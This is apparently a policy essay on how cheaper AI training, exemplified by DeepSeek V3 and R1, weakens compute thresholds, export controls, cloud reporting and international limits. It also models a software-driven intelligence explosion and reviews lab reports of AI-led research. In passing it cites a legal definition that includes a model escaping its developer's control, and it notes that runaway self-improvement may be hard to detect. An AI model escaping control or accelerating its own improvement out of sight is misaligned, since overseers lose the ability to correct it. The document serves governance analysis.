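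Defences that work against many pathogens would help more. These include better ventilation, stocks of protective masks, early detection of outbreaks and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. They take years to build, so governments would have to start well before a dangerous model exists, rather than wait until a closed model is found to be dangerous. Until then, the main protection is that making a biological weapon still takes skill, equipment and materials that people can't get by downloading a model. Checks on materials are especially valuable because they work just as well when someone uses an open model.

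*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable, so it calls for society to become more resilient to them. It also calls for models that are harder to misuse. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), this makes open models more resistant to learning harmful behaviour from a few examples, but no existing method gives reliable assurance once the weights are public.

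Filtering training data may work better for biology than for hacking. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is a small and fairly distinct part of what a model learns, whereas the skill of finding flaws in software is hard to separate from the skill of writing it. A developer could remove much of the biological danger without making its model much less useful. But filtering protects people only if every developer that publishes a capable model does it, and cheaper training increases the number of developers that have to agree.

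## What cheaper training does to oversight based on compute

A government trying to find out who is building a dangerous AI system can spot large training runs more easily than it can track data or algorithms. The runs take thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, while the data and algorithms may fit on a few hard drives. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute suits regulators: they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and only a few companies supply the chips.

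The paper also compares compute with uranium. The comparison is imperfect because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while physics keeps the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb roughly constant. Legal thresholds, export controls on chips, reporting by cloud companies and proposals for an international limit on training all depend on dangerous systems needing a lot of compute, so cheaper training weakens all of them to some extent.

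### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

The main legal thresholds for training compute are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in three American states. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, which added only about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips worked as fast as they had on V3. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold but below the American one. If that estimate is right, R1 matched a model above the European threshold while remaining well below it.

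If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall from F₁ to F₂ is

t = ln(F₁ / F₂) / ln g

With F₁ = 10²⁶, F₂ = 10²⁵ and g = 3, this gives 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years. The table repeats the calculation for three of the measured efficiency rates and for two lower amounts of compute. The last column ends at 10²³ FLOP, where lighter European duties begin.

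| Annual rate | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | From 10²⁶ to V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ | From 10²⁶ to 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |

The times in the last column are probably too short. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so the savings may shrink as runs get smaller. The rates also come from tests of general ability, and nobody has measured how fast the compute requirement is falling for a specific dangerous ability, such as helping with a biological weapon.

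### What the European rules cover

The EU AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its provider must keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses a "systemic risk". The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these additional duties.

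V3's compute puts it in the lower tier, but a model can also enter the upper tier on other grounds. Article 51, which DAC Beachcroft quotes, makes a model's capabilities the legal test and allows the Commission to judge them with benchmarks. The Commission can place a model below the compute threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't capable enough to belong there. The Commission must also adjust the threshold as technology changes. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission concedes compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

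An efficient model can therefore still fall under the stricter European duties, but not automatically. Someone has to notice it, test it and designate it, and the provider may contest that decision. This delay is a serious weakness when the developer plans to publish the weights, because designation after publication can impose duties on the developer but can't retrieve copies already downloaded.

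### What the American state laws cover

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly the same words. New York delayed enforcement until January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

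All three laws also use revenue, but only to decide how much a covered developer has to do. Any frontier developer must publish a basic report on a new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The revenue test spares small companies some expense, but it doesn't extend the laws to any model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

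Having one of the dangerous capabilities that the three laws name does not bring a model under them. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. This definition determines which risks frontier developers have to assess. A model with V3's compute that gave expert help with a biological weapon would be outside all three laws.

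California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the bill, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might in future pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation might then be necessary. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the Legislature would have to adopt any change. At the rates in the table, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 16 with each year of delay.

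### Distilled and modified models

As first passed, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. The bill's sponsors introduced it ten weeks after DeepSeek published its $5.6 million figure for V3, though the text doesn't explain the choice of $5 million.

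The clause would have addressed a weakness, since a distilled model can inherit dangerous abilities without repeating the expensive training. But it would have become outdated quickly, because if costs fall 4× a year, a $5.6 million training run drops below $5 million in about a month. It would not have covered R1's distilled versions anyway, because R1 was not a frontier model under the bill. Legislators later repealed the whole article and replaced it with one closer to California's, without the distillation clause. The governor signed the change on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

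The European guidelines address distillation in their rules for counting compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer must count the operations it used to generate synthetic training data, including data it later discarded. It may leave out failed experiments and synthetic data that was already public. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers therefore doesn't have to count the compute used to generate them if someone else has posted them online.

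When a company distils a model, the original model's training compute also counts, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This rule is stricter than any in the American states, but it is hard to apply when one company distils another's model. A company that distils a rival's closed model rarely knows how much compute the rival used, and one that does so in secret is unlikely to report it.

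The European rule for modified models is looser. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's training. If another company had downloaded V3 and turned it into R1, it would normally have stayed below that limit, despite producing one of the largest improvements in reasoning that the public had seen. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that when the original compute is unknown, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as V3's entire training used.

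| Law | Main threshold | Role of capabilities or revenue | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can designate capable models below the threshold, and providers above it can object | The guidelines count compute for the developer's own synthetic data |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | More duties above $500 million in revenue | No separate rule |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in compute | None in the definition of a frontier model | Covered above $5 million if the teacher was a frontier model |
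| New York's RAISE Act, amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | More duties above $500 million in revenue | No separate rule |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | More duties above $500 million in revenue, with audits from 2028 | No separate rule |

### Are thresholds still a useful first filter?

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is itself uncertain and changing quickly. If so, replacing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ with a new number would also be a guess.

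In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. They consider it a mistake to argue over whether compute or capability is the better test, since regulators can use both. Compute has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

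A filter can fail by missing dangerous models or by catching too many harmless ones. V3 and R1 fell below the thresholds, but R1's low scores in CAISI's hacking tests suggest that they were not very dangerous. The episode therefore shows that the thresholds can miss a near-frontier model, but not that they had already missed one capable of causing a catastrophe. It supports Hooker's prediction more than it refutes Heim and Koessler's modest claim.

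Later work mostly accepts compute thresholds as a filter and tries to fix their weaknesses. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examined four ways to get more capability from less training compute: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model runs. They think legislators can close such loopholes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, calls for a pragmatic compromise between what regulators would like to measure and what they can. *Beyond Training* (2026) keeps thresholds to screen models at the training stage, but argues that they don't govern what happens after training.

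The number of models above any fixed threshold is also a problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful exceed 10²⁶ so far, and cites projections of about 30 in 2027 and over 200 in 2030. Regulators who raise the threshold to focus on the newest models will miss more efficient copies of slightly older ones, but lowering it to catch those copies will mean examining many harmless models.

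Heim and Koessler see promise in effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the methods. If methods improve by a factor of g a year from some reference date, a model trained with F operations t years later has

effective compute = F × gᵗ

V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the methods of a year earlier if g is 3, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ if g is 6. An effective-compute threshold of 10²⁵ with that reference date would therefore have covered V3 or come very close. But the uncertainty grows quickly. After two years, the correction is 9-fold if g is 3 and 256-fold if g is 16. A regulator would need to test each model to find out which correction was right, and it would already learn most of what it wanted to know from those tests.

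### Compute that goes into running a model

Training thresholds also don't account for how developers and users run a finished model. They can let it reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and select the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a model below a training threshold might become as powerful as one above it if someone uses enough compute for inference, which means running the trained model.

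To see how much might be enough, suppose performance depends on training compute F and on the compute I that goes into each answer:

performance = a + k ln F + m ln I

A model with a thirtieth of the training compute can make up the difference by using 30^(k/m) times as much inference, where k and m measure how effective training and inference compute are. That is 30 times as much if the two are equally effective (k = m), and 900 times as much if inference is half as effective (k = 2m). UK AISI paid $1.19 for one long hacking attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 900 times that is about $1,100, which would not deter a serious attacker.

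Real models don't follow this formula indefinitely. Ord acknowledges that extra inference eventually stops helping, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. A model at GPT-4's level might get little benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he reproduces results from the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. It is hard to know how much extra inference can improve a particular model before someone tries, so tests at the time of release may underestimate the improvement.

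Counting inference toward the legal thresholds would be difficult because the total would depend partly on how people use a model, which the developer of an open-weight model can't control or even observe. Ord considers keeping the 10²⁶ threshold for pretraining and adding a smaller one for some other systems, but he still sees inference as a big challenge for governing AI through thresholds. *Beyond Training* found no existing threshold law that attaches a duty to inference. The European guidelines do count inference that produces training data for the next model, but not inference that answers customers.

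### Export controls on chips

Export controls rest on the assumption that a country without enough advanced chips can't build the most capable AI. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Some people thought R1 showed that the controls were failing, because a Chinese company had matched o1 within 130 days of its preview. The controls may even have encouraged efficiency, since the H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100 and DeepSeek's engineers had to work around this. Clark similarly concluded that controlling chips and electricity was no longer enough.

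Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that more efficient training makes it more important to deny chips to rivals, because each chip produces more capability. He said companies don't buy fewer chips when methods improve, because smarter models are so valuable that companies spend the savings on making them. He also disputed that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had bought many of its chips legally, since the United States allowed sales of the H800 until October 2023 and still allowed sales of the H20 when he wrote. Others may have arrived before the ban or through smuggling. He expected the most powerful systems to need millions of chips, which he thought would be much harder to smuggle than tens of thousands.

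The two sides of the debate over export controls are partly measuring different things. If controls leave China with a tenth of the US's compute and both countries have the same methods, the performance gap stays the same as methods improve. But China reaches any given capability 20 months after the US if efficiency rises 4× a year, and only 10 months after if it rises 16× a year. Controls can therefore preserve the US lead even as the delay they impose on China gets shorter. Amodei mostly wanted to preserve the lead, so R1 did little to weaken his case, but it does more to weaken the hope that controls will keep a specific dangerous capability out of China for long.

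Scale also supports Amodei's position. If some of the best new methods help only in very large training runs, a country with fewer chips benefits less from them. Chips also matter after training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four units of inference compute to one of training, and predicts that inference's share will grow. A country that obtains a powerful model still needs chips to run many copies of it, so chip controls may limit how widely a government or company can use AI even when they can't stop it from getting the model.

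Export controls on chip sales to China don't stop a criminal in a country that can buy chips freely from downloading an open-weight model and renting chips to run it. The controls are meant to constrain rival states, and they do almost nothing about R1's effect on misuse by small groups.

### Reporting by cloud providers

Cloud companies rent out chips, so a government could require them to identify their customers and report large training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for developers and called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. According to Crowell & Moring, a later federal order set up a voluntary system for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold.

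Reporting rests on the assumption that a dangerous training run is large and uses rented chips. V3's run used 2,048 chips for nearly two months, which would have been conspicuous, but DeepSeek owned the cluster, so no cloud company would have seen it. Training R1 from V3 would have been much harder to notice. It took 147,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 512 chips running for 12 days, and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/550 of the old reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

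A provider that reported every job of this size would report many ordinary businesses. It would also have trouble telling a dangerous job from a harmless one, because it can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but doesn't necessarily know what the customer is training. A customer can also divide the work among several providers. This is easier with reinforcement learning than with pretraining because the machines have to exchange updates less often, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes.

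The same paper argues that inference offers an opportunity for oversight. If the strongest uses of AI need a great deal of compute each time, people without their own data centres will have to rent it, and cloud companies can check who they are. These checks would help most with large operations, such as thousands of AI agents working at once for months, and less with a small group running one copy of an open-weight model for $40 an hour. Identity checks depend less on a particular amount of compute than reporting thresholds do, so efficiency gains weaken the checks more slowly. Investigators could also use the records after an attack, even if nobody had suspected the customer beforehand.

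### Verifying an international limit

An international agreement to limit training would be stricter than any of these measures. Inspectors would have to find every cluster large enough to train a prohibited model and check what it was doing. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two ways better training methods undermine such inspections. The compute limit for clusters that inspectors already monitor has to fall as dangerous models require less compute to train. Eventually, a dangerous training run also fits on a cluster too small for inspectors to know about. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, the paper argues, controlling AI by limiting compute would probably become infeasible.

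The chips used to train V3 give a rough idea of how long this might take. At about 340 trillion operations a second, one chip performs 1.07 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 9,300 chips running for a year. A cluster of that size needs a large building and a large power supply. The table shows how many chips a year-long run would need to reach the same capability at later dates.

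| Annual rate | At first | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9,300 | about 1,000 | about 115 |
| 6× | 9,300 | about 260 | about 7 |
| 16× | 9,300 | about 36 | 1, for less than two months |

At the $20,000 per chip that Amodei assumed, 36 chips cost about $720,000 and would fit in an ordinary office building. Newer, faster chips would reduce these numbers further. But the 16× rate is probably too high for a world with a working agreement, because it includes the benefit of copying ever stronger models, which nobody could train under the agreement. Someone hiding a small cluster would also gain little from savings that appear only at large scale.

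An agreement could also slow improvements in methods, though limiting large training runs might not be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow progress in algorithms, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, since researchers can exchange ideas without using chips. It would also restrict much harmless work.

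A lower limit requires inspectors to examine more ordinary computing. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP concerns a handful of companies, but a limit of 10²³ would affect almost anyone who trains a language model of moderate size. An agreement could therefore be practical for a few years and then become intrusive or unreliable as training gets cheaper. Those years could still be valuable if governments used them to make AI systems safer, but an agreement that depended on inspection alone would need a plan for the period afterward.

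### Noticing a capability and stopping its spread

Compute-based rules work best for flagging a new capability when it first appears. Leading developers usually use efficiency gains to build better models, so the first system with a dangerous ability will probably come from a developer with a very large budget, even after an efficiency shock among followers. But the 10²⁶ threshold is less reliable when the advance comes from a new method. If Epoch's estimate for o1 is right, OpenAI's first reasoning model was below the threshold.

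Stopping the later spread is much harder. Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and an open-weight developer reproduces it six months later. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 each year, the copy takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP; if it falls by a factor of 16, the copy takes 2.5 × 10²⁵. Either way, the copy is below the threshold in all three American states but still above the European one. A later copy could fall below the European threshold 20 months after the original at the slower rate, or 10 months after it at the faster one. By then, anyone can already download the first copy.

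Regulators could try to prevent that publication by lowering their thresholds or designating the model in time, but every country with a capable developer would have to do the same. Reporting on the original model is less ambitious. If the developer tests the model properly and tells the authorities what it can do, the authorities have several months to repair software, tighten checks on DNA orders or warn hospitals before an open copy exists. None of the three state laws requires a developer to wait for those preparations before releasing the model.

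## What efficiency shocks show about software-driven acceleration

Forecasts of how soon a compute threshold will go out of date assume that methods improve at a steady rate, such as 3× or 16× a year. So far, people have done most of the research behind that improvement. If AI systems took over the work, the rate could rise and keep rising without any new chips that a government could count.

Software-driven acceleration would be a feedback loop in which better methods let the same chips do more AI research, which finds still better methods. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the AI-evaluation non-profit METR and eight other economists, explains why it might not. The difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster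 than AI adds researchers, or the research could run short of something that AI can't supply.

### When the loop speeds up

Suppose that efficiency A depends on I, the total amount of research that anyone has done so far:

A = constant × I^r

The exponent r is the return to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that better methods reduce the compute needed to run AI as well as to train it. The amount of research AI does each month is then proportional to A.

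Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems now get through research twice as fast. The doubling time therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is 1.2, because each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and slows if r is 0.7, because each takes 1.35 times as long. The table starts from a doubling time of six months, or 4× a year, and shows the loop over ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000×.

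| r | Each doubling time compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years. This is impossible, so something has to end the acceleration. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes a limit to efficiency in its model. The model also allows for an initial jump when AI takes over the research, and for the waste from many researchers working at the same time instead of building on one another's results.

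The early stages would be hard to recognise. At r = 1.2 the second doubling takes 5.3 months instead of 6, a difference smaller than the error in any existing measurement of efficiency. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

### Estimates of r

When efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for some time, r is the ratio of their growth rates:

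r = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues use a factor of 3 for both efficiency and effort, which makes r exactly 1, the border between acceleration and fading. The efficiency figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The effort figure is based on estimates that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold.

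Small changes in these inputs move r across the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate from Gundlach's team of 2.5× a year for pretraining at the largest scale, and a 2026 estimate from Anson Ho of 10× a year for all stages of training combined.

| Efficiency growth per year | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.3 | 0.8 |
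| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The bottom row probably overstates what AI researchers could achieve by themselves. Much of the recent improvement may have come from better training data, some of which companies buy from people. If the measure of research effort excludes this spending, the ratio is too high. AI systems may also learn to produce this data, in which case the higher figures would be closer to correct.

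Catch-up rates, such as MIRI's 16× a year, don't belong in the formula because followers learn from the developers ahead of them. Dividing followers' progress by their own effort would give a very high r, which wouldn't apply to the feedback loop at the frontier, where developers have nobody ahead to learn from. This is the main difficulty in inferring anything about r from R1.

Ege Erdil and colleagues surveyed estimates of r for several kinds of software in 2024. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Erdil and colleagues found a value above 1 possible, but that their evidence was imperfect and varied by field. The range of plausible values for r is still wide enough that software progress could either accelerate or fade.

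### Whether research needs more chips

A high r is enough for acceleration only if extra thinking leads to extra research. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. With a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu describe this with a number σ, which measures how easily research can replace compute K with labour L, whether human or artificial. If the two have equal weight, research effort is

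F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose labour grows 100-fold and compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, research effort only doubles, and adding more labour won't raise it further. When σ is below 1, the loop can accelerate only if each advance makes the next one so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

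One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the estimate depends on how far the companies switched from staff to compute in response. The first version gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

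In the second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Models grew so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

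So the same data support both sides of the debate, depending on what counts as an input. The data are also thin, and Whitfill and Wu had nothing better than one press report about OpenAI to go on, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments per company, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, nine times as much as to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio of research to training compute would not change σ, but a shift in that ratio over the years would.

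Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought had already replied to the bottleneck argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so AI researchers could keep speeding up their own tests. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms improve the experiments and the final model in the same proportion, so a laboratory that had enough compute for ten experiments at the scale of its best model still has enough for only ten.

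The disagreement is about whether small experiments reliably predict results at full scale. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale does, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-scale test would use, and chips are not much of a constraint. AI systems might also become better than people at predicting full-scale results from small tests. But some of the most valuable past improvements, such as the transformer, showed their full benefit only at large scale, and researchers who relied on small tests would have undervalued them.

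In an essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue for settling this question directly with experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

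### What R1 adds

DeepSeek's experience somewhat supports the view that labour can replace chips, because its engineers worked around much of the handicap that export rules imposed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many methods whose gains appear only at large scale because they kept getting more compute, and that they might find other methods if their compute stopped growing. DeepSeek was closer to that position than OpenAI or Google, and it found savings.

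Some of those savings have low limits, though. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can improve at most twofold. The same kind of limit applies to keeping chips computing while they exchange data. Engineers can also shorten the numbers in a calculation only a few times before the model gets worse.

A gain in one part of the process also helps less as the other parts become the bottleneck. If two necessary steps each use half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total compute falls to 50.5% of its original level, slightly less than a twofold gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one kind of improvement until no more of that kind remains.

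R1-Zero is better evidence for the loop than V3's low cost. DeepSeek rewarded right answers and little else, and that was enough to make the model far better at competition mathematics. Other ideas this simple and effective may remain undiscovered, and a large number of AI researchers might find them quickly. The experiment was also small, since R1's whole reinforcement-learning stage used about one-nineteenth of the chip time that went into V3. At least in this area of AI research, the supply of chips was not what limited progress.

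That advantage may have been temporary, since experiments with a new method take little compute only until developers scale it up. And the R1-Zero test needed little compute only because DeepSeek had already trained a strong base model.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term, concentrated in fields such as programming and mathematics where answers are easy to check. R1-Zero fits this pattern well, because its training depended on answers that a program could check. It provides little evidence about research judgement, such as choosing which expensive experiment to run, where the right answer may take months to appear.

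R1 is much weaker evidence about r itself. Estimating r requires both the efficiency gained and the research effort that produced it, and DeepSeek's published costs leave out the effort, which may have included many failed experiments. V3's cost was also close to the existing trend, which is compatible with almost any r. For example, efficiency would rise 4× a year if r were 0.8 and research effort grew 5.7× a year, or if r were 1.3 and effort grew 2.9× a year. V3 would have cost the same in either case, but once effort depended on efficiency alone, the loop would fade if r were 0.8 and accelerate if r were 1.3.

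Another problem is that the speed at which a follower copies an advance is weak evidence of how long the next one will take to find. There is also a selection effect, since many teams work under tight budgets and the one that became widely known did unusually well.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two contributions to the loop, using a model where research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. Greater efficiency gives more AI work per chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI could handle 80% of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, even unlimited free AI would make research only five times as fast. The fall in the price of o1-level reasoning moved developers towards such a limit, but only more capable models can raise it.

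Progress can also speed up without any feedback from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then a trend two to three times as steep on three measures of ability, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration. People invented the methods behind these models, but someone who saw only the test scores might have mistaken the change for the start of an intelligence explosion.

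### Reports from inside the laboratories

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that benchmarks can show that a model is good at research tasks, but not how much the model speeds up research. Measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the AI companies, which published a good deal of it during 2026.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed of these measures. It uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude was not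 fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

Claude also did the measuring. One agent searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 research activities, another investigated how staff had carried them out, and a third rated the AI's contribution (Vlădescu, 2026, *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI rate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A consistent bias would distort the 26% figure, but it could hardly explain a rise from under 1% in six months unless the records or the raters also changed.

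The share of activities Claude leads does not directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time supervising. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

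Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code output to reach what looks like a higher figure. The company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that code quality had not changed, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Both claims can be true. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and compute most of the rest. If σ is 1, research effort grows with the cube root of labour. Doubling every researcher's output would raise research effort by only 26%, and researchers would have to become eight times as productive to double it.

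OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its staff use AI. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, the median researcher would spend $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI would not spend this much on agents it found useless, but spending is an input to research, and it could rise for a long time before discoveries did.

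AI's discoveries have looked less impressive when measured more closely. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* includes a timeline of 82 improvements that together made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4% each. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, mostly on ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models the already optimised program and budgets of up to $10,000, the models improved it only slightly.

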